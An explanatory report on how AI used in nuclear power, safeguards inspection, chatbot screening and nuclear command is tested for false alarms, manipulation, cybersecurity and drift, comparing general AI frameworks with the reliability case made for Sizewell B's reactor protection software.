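# Testing AI for nuclear uses: false alarms, manipulation, security and drift

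## Nuclear uses of AI and the ways they can fail

Power stations use artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor equipment, inspectors use it to look for missing nuclear material, chatbot companies use it to identify people who want help with a weapon, and armed forces have begun to bring it into the networks around nuclear command. Nearly all of these systems rely on machine learning. Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows, whereas in machine learning, developers run an algorithm over a large set of examples to produce a model that classifies or predicts new data.

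The nuclear industry judges new technology on safety, security and safeguards, and *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) applies all three to AI. Safety means preventing accidents and unintended releases of radiation. Security means protecting against theft, intruders and deliberate releases. Safeguards are the checks, mostly accounting for nuclear material, that keep civil nuclear technology out of weapons.

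How far AI has spread depends on what one counts. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which found that nearly all 94 US reactors had received an offer of AI tools during the year and that most had accepted. One of the tools is a virtual assistant for staff. Yet examples in operational use are still few, especially where AI supports a safety-related function, according to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Dudenhoeffer (2025), in *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector*, had expected as much: without settled ways to test AI or explain its outputs, he thought its use in direct support of safety systems unlikely in the near term. (Readers who consult American documents will meet another name for the same technology. Since an executive order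 of September 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains.)

### Four groups of uses

Uses in plant operation and protection range from maintenance planning to the automatic systems that shut a reactor down. In July 2026 Nuclearn (2026), an American company, launched a product that combines sensor readings with work orders, operators' logs and design documents to help engineers tell a nuisance alarm from a real equipment fault. It is in use at several plants. The company reports faster diagnosis and response, but speed does not show how often the diagnosis is right. A false alarm in these uses wastes engineers' time, and loses revenue if it leads operators to cut power. At the Limerick station in Pennsylvania, AI caught miscalibrated sensors before they set off power reductions that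 would have cost millions, according to *Nuclear’s Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI*, a post on the consultancy Verdantix's blog. A missed event lets a fault grow, which may lead to a broken pump if the AI is a maintenance tool, or to a damaged core and a release of radiation if it is part of a protection system.

Safeguards inspectors, border guards and site security officers all look for rare wrongdoing in a mass of ordinary activity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025 and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in NDTV's *'Nuclear Plants Were Hacked, Working To Prevent It': Global Watchdog*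 that the agency had brought AI into this work, with its experts reviewing the results, because it could not hire 50 more inspectors for every new reactor. The same difficulty of finding rare events arises with radiation detectors at borders and with software that looks for odd behaviour among employees ("insiders"). A false alarm can lead to a wasted inspection, a lorry held at a crossing, an employee under suspicion or, at worst, an untrue accusation against a government, while a missed event may mean that the material for a weapon is gone.

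Chatbot makers also need to detect the few users who may want help with a nuclear weapon. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. A false alarm interrupts a student or a reactor engineer, or puts their conversation under review. One such mistake does little harm, but a popular service can make a great many of them. If the classifier misses a worrying conversation, the chatbot may give a would-be bomb-maker knowledge he lacked, though he would still face many other obstacles, above all getting the nuclear material.

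The most serious errors are those in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning of attack and direct nuclear forces. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge that nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon, though they identify one already under way, in NC3 cybersecurity. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives a more alarming account, based on contracts and commanders' statements, in which AI is also entering systems meant to predict a launch before it happens. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but warnings come before that decision and shape it. Erin Dumbacher, whose Foreign Affairs analysis appears in Bulgarian in Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите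 видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, fears that an intelligence system supported by AI could report an enemy mobilisation that is not taking place. Warning systems made such mistakes long before AI. A false alarm could bring retaliation for an attack that never happened, and a missed attack could deprive leaders of the few minutes they have to respond.

Designers can often choose the direction in which a system errs. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR by the safety consultancy, gives the example of face recognition at a gate, which designers can tune towards refusing entry. Similarly, a needless reactor shutdown is expensive but usually safe. Missile warning has no comparable safe side, because a false alarm and a missed attack can both end in catastrophe. Regulators and their advisers can easily miss this difference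 when they grade uses of AI by autonomy and consequence of failure, as Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) does, because two uses with the same grade can need opposite tuning.

### Four properties to test

False alarms and misses are the errors that a detector makes on ordinary inputs. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Its detection rate is the share of real events that it flags, and the rest are misses. Most detectors score each input and raise an alarm when the score is above a chosen level, called the alarm setting. A lower setting catches more events but also flags more harmless inputs. Neither rate means much without the other, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. In ONR's example of AI that searches for hidden defects in components, somebody has to redo work if the AI reports a defect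 that does not exist, and a real defect stays in the plant if the AI misses it. ONR wants engineers to consider the balance between these errors when they write the system's requirements.

Adversarial manipulation means deliberately altering a model, its inputs or its training data so that it gives wrong outputs. Unlike ordinary hacking, it may require no access to the computer, only to whatever the camera or sensor is pointing at. ONR considers AI systems uniquely susceptible to such attacks and expects operators to know the origin of all data, models and software from outside suppliers.

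Conventional cybersecurity protects the computers and networks on which the AI runs. Fuming Jiang, a safety and security director at the IAEA, told NDTV that hackers had already attacked nuclear power plants. In 2019 intruders reached the administrative network of India's Kudankulam plant, but they did not reach its control systems, which were on a separate network.

Drift is a change after testing, in the data or in what the data mean, that makes earlier test results a poor guide. It can happen when a plant replaces a pump, a sensor slowly loses its calibration, or smugglers change their methods. The model's answers get worse even though the model itself hasn't changed. ONR warns that planned upgrades and unintended shifts in the data can both invalidate what an operator previously showed about a system.

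A good result on one of these properties is weak evidence of a good result on the others. An error rate is an average over a collected set of inputs, but an attacker searches for the inputs on which the model fails, and a model with an excellent average can still have plenty of them. Adelard explains that the output of a trained model is often an irregular function of its input, with odd cases scattered through it, so correct answers at two tested points do not guarantee a correct answer between them. There are also far too many possible images or videos to test them all. Failures are more likely on inputs that the training data represent poorly, such as those that arise when another component has broken, which is when operators most need a monitor to work.

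Computer security is separate from resistance to doctored scenes. A well-protected server still processes a doctored scene that reaches it through the ordinary camera, and an intruder who breaks in could replace a model that copes with such scenes or overwrite its output. Drift means that every other test result eventually goes out of date. The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on fresh data, but as Adelard points out, changing a model alters its behaviour on all inputs, including those it used to get right, so the testers have to start again. New training data also give an attacker another way to tamper with the model. If a model keeps learning in service, developers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases.

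### Why most alarms about rare events are false

A detector can do well on all four properties and still raise alarms that are nearly always false if the event it is meant to detect is rare. The share of inputs in which the event occurs is called the base rate.

If a detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and one input in a million is a real event, only about one alarm in a thousand will be real. A billion inputs would contain 1,000 real events and 999,999,000 harmless inputs. The detector would flag 990 of the real events and miss 10. It would also flag 0.1% of the harmless inputs, or 999,999. Staff would therefore receive 1,000,989 alarms, of which 990, or about one in 1,011, would be real.

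In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate,

share of alarms that are real = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With an event this rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. Cutting that rate tenfold would raise the share from one in 1,011 to about one in 102, while perfect detection would raise it only to one in 1,001.

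If each of 1,400 cameras took one picture a minute (an assumed pace), a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about 2,000 false alarms a day. People who have just checked a thousand false alarms are unlikely to study the next alarm closely. The chief executive of Nuclearn, whose company sells a remedy, counts this "alarm fatigue" among the biggest risks facing the nuclear industry.

A second sensor can help a great deal. Suppose it has the same two rates and watches the same scene, and staff act only when both sensors fire. If the sensors err independently, their rates multiply. Both fire on one harmless input in a million (0.001 × 0.001), so a billion inputs produce about 1,000 false alarms instead of a million. Both fire on 98.01% of real events, or 980 out of 1,000, so about half of all alarms are real. However, misses double from 10 to 20. Where a miss is the worse error, designers can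 have staff act when either sensor fires. The system then misses only one real event in 10,000 but produces nearly twice as many false alarms as a single sensor.

This all assumes that the sensors err independently, but real sensors seldom do so completely. The same low sun can cause errors in two cameras of different makes, and two models may have been trained on the same data. The table shows the results when some fraction of each sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the other sensor. It assumes that misses remain independent.

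| Arrangement (staff act only if every sensor fires) | Real events flagged, of 1,000 | False alarms per billion inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 999,999 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Two sensors, independent | 980 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 2 |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 980 | about 11,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms shared | 980 | about 101,000 | about 1 in 104 |

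If both sensors share just one false alarm in a hundred, most of the benefit of using two is lost, and a short trial could easily miss so small an overlap. Engineers call the general problem common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several layers that they had counted as independent. It is a constant threat to defence in depth, the practice of placing several independent layers of protection between a fault and an accident. Manipulation makes the problem worse, because an attacker who knows about both sensors can create the common cause on purpose.

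### Assurance cases

Error rates, attack trials and security audits are evidence, but someone still has to explain why they justify relying on a particular system for a particular job. Engineers call the evidence and the explanation together assurance. An assurance case sets them out as a structured argument that an outsider can audit, and it is usually called a safety case if the claim concerns safety.

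*Assurance Cases* (Stroud, 2026) outlines the British history of the practice. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 moved the law from detailed rules towards goals and left companies to show how they met those goals. In 1988, a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's report on the disaster led to a duty on offshore operators to submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable. Most regulated sectors in Britain now use such cases.

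Stroud uses his car as an everyday example. The claim is that the car is roadworthy, and the evidence is a certificate from its annual inspection. It passed in April 2026, but the inspector noted a nail in one tyre and a cracked lamp. The certificate is evidence of the car's condition on the day of the test. Whether it still supports the claim in December depends on the argument linking the certificate to the claim, and on what has happened to that tyre.

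An invented case for a program that watches a store of nuclear fuel could run as follows:

- Claim: over the next year, the program will flag at least 99% of removals of fuel containers from this store.
- Argument: it did better than that in a trial, the trial resembled real removals, and the operator will repeat the trial after any change to the cameras or the model.
- Evidence: the program missed 4 of 2,000 staged removals, and the operator has written the repeat trials into its procedures.

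Setting out the case this way makes its weak points easy to find. The people who staged the removals may not have behaved like thieves, who would try to hide the container. The promise to repeat the trial covers changes the operator makes but not changes it fails to notice. The case also leaves out false alarms, manipulation and intruders, so even a reader who accepts all of it has no reason to trust the program against an attacker.

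The argument is usually the hardest part to supply for AI. Engineers who assure conventional software start from a complete description of what it should do and trace each requirement into the design. Adelard observes that AI components lack such a description and that the training data in effect take its place. Assurance then depends heavily on testing, which cannot cover all inputs and needs enormous numbers of trials to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Test material may also be scarce. ONR notes that careful manufacturing leaves few real defects for an inspection model to learn from.

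Research commissioned by ONR has so far found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences. It also concluded that AI could be used in a wide range of nuclear applications if operators combined it with other technology. The assurance case then makes its claim about the whole system, which could include, for example, a conventional device that still shuts down the reactor when the AI is wrong.

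## What general AI frameworks require and what they leave open

Anyone who builds or buys AI for nuclear work can turn to three general frameworks. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate industry. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation follows it. The EU AI Act is a law that has been in force since August 2024, and its strictest rules for AI systems in use apply to those it classes as "high-risk".

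All three deal with errors, manipulation, cybersecurity and drift. None gives a numerical limit for any of them.

| | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms and misses | Measure both on realistic data | Test against the organisation's own criteria | Declare accuracy; test against thresholds that the provider sets |
| Manipulation and cybersecurity | Evaluate and document | Cover in the risk assessment | Take measures against poisoned data, deceptive inputs and intruders |
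| Drift | Monitor in operation | Monitor in operation | Monitor after sale; reassess after a substantial change |
| Who chooses the limits | The organisation, or its regulator | The organisation | The provider, at an "appropriate" level |
| Military uses | No exemption, but voluntary | No exemption, but voluntary | Exempt if exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

NIST's AI risk management framework has four functions: govern (set policies), map (identify a particular system's risks), measure (test for them) and manage (decide what to do about them). The measure function comes closest to what a nuclear operator needs. Test data should represent the conditions of use, and the organisation should document how far the results hold outside the conditions in which developers built the system. It should also demonstrate that the system can fail safely, particularly when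 operating beyond the limits of its knowledge, and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's "risk tolerance". The framework does not set that tolerance, and organisations may choose which parts of it to apply.

Version 1.0 is still current, though a revision is under way. According to the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which affects testing. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a version for critical infrastructure in April, which may be more relevant. One of its examples is a plant monitoring system that is hardened against adversarial input and watched for changes that take it outside the conditions in which it was verified. The example covers both manipulation and drift, but the note gives no limit for either.

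Versions adapted for other fields add detail but not necessarily firmer limits. The version for banks and insurers has 230 controls, none mandatory. Those described in Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* mostly call for policies, procedures and records. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) explains that the agency's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity also offers recommended considerations rather than specific requirements.

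The EU AI Act goes further. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lives. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but lets the providers choose the thresholds.

The EU AI Act's coverage of nuclear uses is patchy. Its high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, which could include some monitors at power stations, and software that monitors employees' behaviour, which could include tools for detecting insiders. Components that serve only cybersecurity do not count as safety components, so a detector of attacks on a plant's network may fall outside the high-risk rules. Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to assess and reduce serious risks,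 but the Act sets no error rates for this either. The Act does not cover missile warning.

A supplier's deadline also depends on whether a proposed amendment passes. Under the original timetable, most high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

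### A certified process and a proven system

An auditor who certifies a company to ISO/IEC 42001 examines how the company runs its AI work. The auditor checks whether the company has a policy, whether it assessed the risks and the effects on people, whether staff carried out the tests that the company's own procedures call for, and whether managers acted on the results. The company must also justify leaving out any of the controls in the standard's annex.

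One operator may require the program that watches a store of nuclear fuel to flag 99% of removals, while another settles for 90%. If both give reasons for their choice, run their tests and keep good records, both could earn a certificate, although the second operator's program may miss ten times as many thefts.

To show that the program meets a limit, someone must specify the model version, the alarm setting, the cameras, the kinds of removal that count and the limit itself. Testers then need enough trials to rule out a worse rate at a stated confidence level. Their result applies only to that program in that store, so an operator with other cameras cannot rely on it. A management certificate, by contrast, can cover a company with dozens of models, including some it has not yet built.

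An operator needs both a trial and a good management process. Good management cannot replace the trial, but it makes sure that somebody repeats it when the result goes out of date because a camera has been moved or the model retrained. It should also make somebody responsible for looking for changes that would otherwise go unnoticed, which was a weak point in the fuel-store case.

### Why the frameworks leave the numbers open

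NIST wrote its framework for organisations of every size, in every sector and for every use, and it considers acceptable risk highly dependent on context. For example, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give a maintenance team that runs 50 checks a day one false alarm every 20 days. The same rate would give the inspectors with 1,400 cameras about 2,000 a day. A single limit for both would be either stricter than the maintenance team needs or too loose to be useful to the inspectors.

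The agency also gives the technical reason that experts do not yet agree on robust ways to measure AI risk across different uses, and that a poor measure can be oversimplified or gamed. It therefore advises organisations to follow their own sector's risk criteria where these exist and to define a reasonable risk tolerance where they do not. It concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts.

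These are good reasons not to set one number for everything, but they don't justify leaving a particular nuclear use without one. The framework refers users to their regulators for that number. Nuclear regulators have begun to write principles for AI, but an operator cannot use the general frameworks to judge whether those principles are strict enough.

General advice can also mislead readers when they first decide which systems need the most attention. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) suggests that AI may need less urgent attention if it interacts only with other computers and was trained on non-sensitive data, such as measurements of the physical environment. That is sensible when the comparison is with software that screens job applicants, but the description also exactly fits a model that reads a reactor's pressure sensors and passes its output to a shutdown system. A careful reader will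 still reach the right answer, because the guidance adds that such systems can affect safety and that, where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them.

### What an average score hides

An operator who does choose a numerical measure may choose accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct. Accuracy is nearly useless for rare events. If one input in a million is a real event, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9999% accurate.

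An average can also hide how consistently a model performs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. They scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they had the ability to answer correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86%, with the best at 92% and the worst at about 80%. Among all 18 models, the gap between the four-attempt score and the consistency score ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

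The failure rates should not be applied to nuclear work. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in earlier trials, so the exam is harder for AI than a random set of easy questions would be. The scores will also date quickly. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months. The results still matter to anyone considering giving surveillance pictures to a general-purpose model, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

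The gap between single and repeated success is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a model is right with probability *p* on each try, and its errors are independent, then

chance of being right *n* times in a row = *p*ⁿ

A model that is right 97% of the time has an 89% chance of getting four tries in a row right and less than a 5% chance of getting a hundred in a row right.

Errors need not be independent, however. Another model with the same average of 97% might fail on the same 3% of inputs every time. It would do better on a test of repeated tries, since it would be right four times in a row on 97% of inputs. Yet a thief might prefer to face this model, because he would need to find only one scene that fools it and could then reuse it. Rerunning the same test set doesn't help to find such weak spots, but testing close variants of each input does, as does having people search for them deliberately.

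### A defence framework built on claims

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns general guidance into a procedure for the US Department of Defense, drawing on the civilian risk framework and existing military safety standards. The procedure starts from the claim that a system used within a stated scope will do what its users need and will not create risks they cannot accept at any point in its life. Developers divide this claim into smaller ones and build an assurance case for them.

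The work has three phases. Before the main tests, developers describe the mission, the operating conditions and foreseeable misuse, write the claims, and settle what evidence will count and who will judge it. They then test the system, improve it and retest it until the judges accept the case. To keep that acceptance valid once the system is in service, the operators must monitor it for drift, treat retraining as a controlled modification, and reassess the system at regular intervals and after major changes.

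For the fuel-store program, the scope would specify the cameras, containers and lighting. Separate claims would cover missed removals, false alarms, thieves who try to fool the cameras, intruders who reach the server, and changes over time. A developer who left out any of these claims, as in the simple case, would have to explain why.

The procedure also brings together reviews that usually run separately. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for ordinary software flaws but never tries doctored inputs, and a safety board that confirms a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, unaware that a doctored sensor reading could make the robot move dangerously. Both groups approve the system without testing for this danger. Nuclear organisations split their work between safety, security and safeguards, so they could easily make the same mistake.

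Still, the procedure sets no acceptable level of performance or risk. Developers establish how stakeholders will express their confidence, and a system counts as "assured" once those stakeholders have enough confidence and accept the case. A sponsor in a hurry could accept weak evidence while following every step. But the procedure does provide a place to write the limit down and a record of who accepted it, which makes a lax choice easier to challenge.

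### The dispute over weakened thresholds

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), by two researchers at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, centres on who should choose the limit. It starts from how engineers learned to judge nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and a pioneer of risk analysis, held that in a democracy technical experts should estimate a risk and the public's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life, and a design target at least a thousand times lower.

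Governments have not agreed on anything similar for AI. The researchers say that AI companies and groups concerned with "AI safety" have set their own tolerances instead, and justify them by a race with China and speculative threats to human existence. These groups have also borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) and loosened their meanings. A system can then appear to have passed the scrutiny a reactor gets, even though nobody has compared it with an accepted limit. The researchers fear that this practice will spread, since military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones.

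Part of this case rests on AI's poor performance, and models have improved a good deal since 2025. The argument about thresholds doesn't depend on that, because even an excellent model needs something to be measured against. A better objection is that general AI frameworks never contained numerical thresholds, so the lack of them doesn't show that standards have fallen. The danger is greatest where AI takes over a job that already has a limit. If a conventional protection system had to meet a numerical target, and its AI replacement is accepted on the basis of a management certificate and a good average score, the threshold has fallen even though no one decided to lower it.

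Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a standard for acceptance, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. NIST, by contrast, considers some human baseline necessary when AI is to assist or replace people. A baseline is useful because an operator can use it to judge whether a change is likely to make things worse, but it is too weak to be the standard for acceptance. Inspectors with the same error rate tend to make different mistakes, while copies of one model will all make the same mistake, and anyone who discovers it can exploit it at every site.

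General AI frameworks refer users to sector rules, but the nuclear industry's own thresholds may be less secure than the frameworks assume. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has put pressure on regulators to let reactors be built faster and to reconsider two long-standing principles. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The other, ALARA, requires operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. A US executive order of May 2025 called for reconsidering both, and Guerra and Khlaaf see it as part of a wider loss of independence among nuclear regulators.

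They also object to using language models to draft licensing documents. Engineers come to understand why a plant is safe, and compare possible designs, by writing the safety argument. Quickly generating a fluent text would defeat that purpose, and a small error in it could have serious consequences later.

None of this directly changes the false-alarm rate that an AI monitor ought to meet. It matters because an AI framework that defers to nuclear rules can be no stricter than those rules. Nuclear risk estimates have also been wrong before. Guerra and Khlaaf recount how the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 first estimated the probabilities of severe accidents, from core damage to deaths among the public. It relied on uncertain equipment data and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing, and the US regulator moved away from it in 1979. The method remained in use and improved. An openly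 stated limit can be criticised and corrected in this way, which is hard with a word like "appropriate".

### The cost of delay

Strict rules can keep useful systems out of service. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive and waste scarce resources. Kapusta and colleagues think the US military must field AI much faster than it fielded earlier technology to stay competitive. In nuclear power, a maintenance tool that arrives two years late cannot help with the faults that develop in the meantime. International inspectors already say they cannot hire enough people to keep up with new reactors.

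But the defence researchers blame the delays on uncertainty about what developers must show and on separate offices that make them repeat tests and rewrite the same reports, not on strictness. They recommend clear requirements and shared evidence. If they are right, a published limit could reduce delays, because a supplier could design for it from the start instead of guessing what a regulator will find appropriate.

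How much delay matters also depends on the equipment already in place. If an AI tool only advises engineers, and a conventional device will shut down the reactor whatever the tool advises, the tool's errors do less harm and a looser limit is reasonable. Holding it to the standard of a protection system would sacrifice real benefits for little extra safety. If the AI would itself be the protection system, or would be used to warn leaders of incoming missiles, delay means keeping equipment whose failures people have had decades to study. The case for adopting AI quickly is much weaker there, and the case for a fixed limit chosen by someone other than the supplier is strongest.

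## Sizewell B: proving the reliability of reactor protection software

For more than thirty years, Britain's nuclear regulators have limited the reliability that operators may claim for conventional software. An early case was Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast that has generated electricity since 1995. According to The Independent, it was the first in the UK with a computerised primary safety system. Such a protection system monitors measurements like temperature, pressure and neutron flux, and shuts down ("trips") the reactor if they leave the safe range. It rarely has to act, so engineers judge it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when it should.

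The system contains no machine learning, and engineers could read its rules, yet its reliability was still hard to prove.

### The evidence behind the safety case

Sizewell B has two protection systems. A minister told Parliament that the computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and that a secondary system without computers would act as back-up for the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989). Each system has four channels and acts when two of them agree, so one broken sensor can neither shut down the reactor nor prevent a shutdown. Having four channels is little help against a programming mistake, because four copies of a faulty program can all fail on the same input.

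The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, load fuel until it had approved a safety case for the complete protection system, according to Hansard (1990). For the software, it wanted a demonstration of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing, a minister explained in Hansard's *Sizewell B*. Members of the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety still feared that such complex software would contain undetected design faults and that the secondary system would be too weak a back-up, The Independent reported. The British Computer Society sent an open letter with suggestions, but the inspectorate thought it raised no safety issues beyond those already being addressed, according to Hansard (1993).

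Nuclear Electric reviewed and analysed the software that Westinghouse had supplied. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers one part of this work, static analysis, which means examining a program's code without running it. Nuclear Electric's engineers also developed a way to show that the program stored in the memory chips matched the source code. They needed dynamic testing to see how the equipment behaved. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme that used a representative set of the equipment and a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

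Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) recount in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that reliability tests subjected the primary system to 5,000 simulated demands, to support a claimed probability of failure on demand of one in a thousand. The primary system was only part of the protection. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, gives the overall requirement as one in ten million, a figure also proposed as a limit on accidental nuclear launch. The operator could meet the requirement by multiplying one in a thousand for the primary system by one in 10,000 for the secondary.

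As with the paired sensors, this multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. The argument for independence relied on the secondary system being simple hardware, which cannot share a programming fault with a computer. If 1% of the primary system's failures had a cause that also disabled the secondary system, the two would fail together at least once in 100,000 demands, a hundred times more often than the requirement allowed.

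### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

If a system fails on a share *p* of demands, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want *n* to be so large that a system this bad would probably have failed at least once. If they accept a risk α of passing it by luck, they need

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, −ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly *p*, so

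*n* ≈ ln(1/α) / *p*

The confidence level is 1 − α. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3.0, and at 99% it is about 4.6. The last column of the table assumes one test a minute, day and night.

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence | Time for the 95% tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2 days |
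| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 57 years |

By this formula, 5,000 demands without a failure give 99.3% confidence in a claim of at most one failure per thousand demands. This means that a system that missed the claim would have had at most a 0.7% chance of passing all the tests. It does not mean that the claim has a 99.3% chance of being true.

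A system has to be much more reliable than the claim being tested to have a good chance of passing. If the claim is one failure in 1,000 demands, a system that fails once in 10,000 still has a 37% chance of failing at least one of 4,600 tests. A program that misses 4 removals in 2,000, like the one in the fuel-store example, would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing all 4,600 tests. After any failure, engineers have to correct the software and restart the tests from zero, as Bishop and Povyakalo explain.

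These tests also don't measure false alarms. To put an upper bound on the rate of needless shutdowns, testers must run a separate set of harmless inputs, and they can apply the same formula to the results.

### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Some industries need a failure rate far lower than one in a thousand. Civil airliners, for example, must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying. They argue that nobody can show by testing that complex software meets it.

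Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and an observer has no other reason to trust it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that it will run for another *t* hours as

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To establish an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers must first observe a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

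Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In tests of a command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time rose nearly twelvefold. In data on some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run will show that it hasn't.

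Littlewood and Strigini accept that extremely reliable products exist. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But that evidence came from running many copies for a long time, and a regulator has to decide before a product has such a record.

Fast computers make testing time less of an obstacle, because a developer can spread 30 million simulated inputs over many machines and finish in days. The value of the tests then depends on how well the simulator represents real demands. If one real demand in a million is of a kind that the simulator never produces, the tests provide no evidence about how the system handles it, and a cautious assessor must assume that the system fails on it every time. No number of simulated tests could then support a claim of fewer than one failure per million demands.

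### What the British regulator accepts

One solution is to design a plant so that it never depends on ultra-reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cited British draft guidance from 1991, under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software in a nuclear plant would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. ONR still considers this the best reliability anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system, though it would assess a stronger case if advances in software engineering made one possible.

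Most systems get less credit. ONR divides them into three classes by their importance to safety, and the strongest claims it normally accepts are one failure in 10,000 demands for the top class, one in 1,000 for the middle class and one in 100 for the lowest. An operator who has no robust justification should claim no better than about three failures in ten demands, which gives the software almost no credit for reducing risk.

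Even 46,000 tests without a failure would not be enough on their own to support a claimed failure probability of one in 10,000. ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on how engineers built and examined it, with statistics in support. In the first part of this case, which ONR calls production excellence, developers should follow recognised standards, trace the design back to a clear specification and test every function. People who did not design the system should carry out the final checks against the specification.

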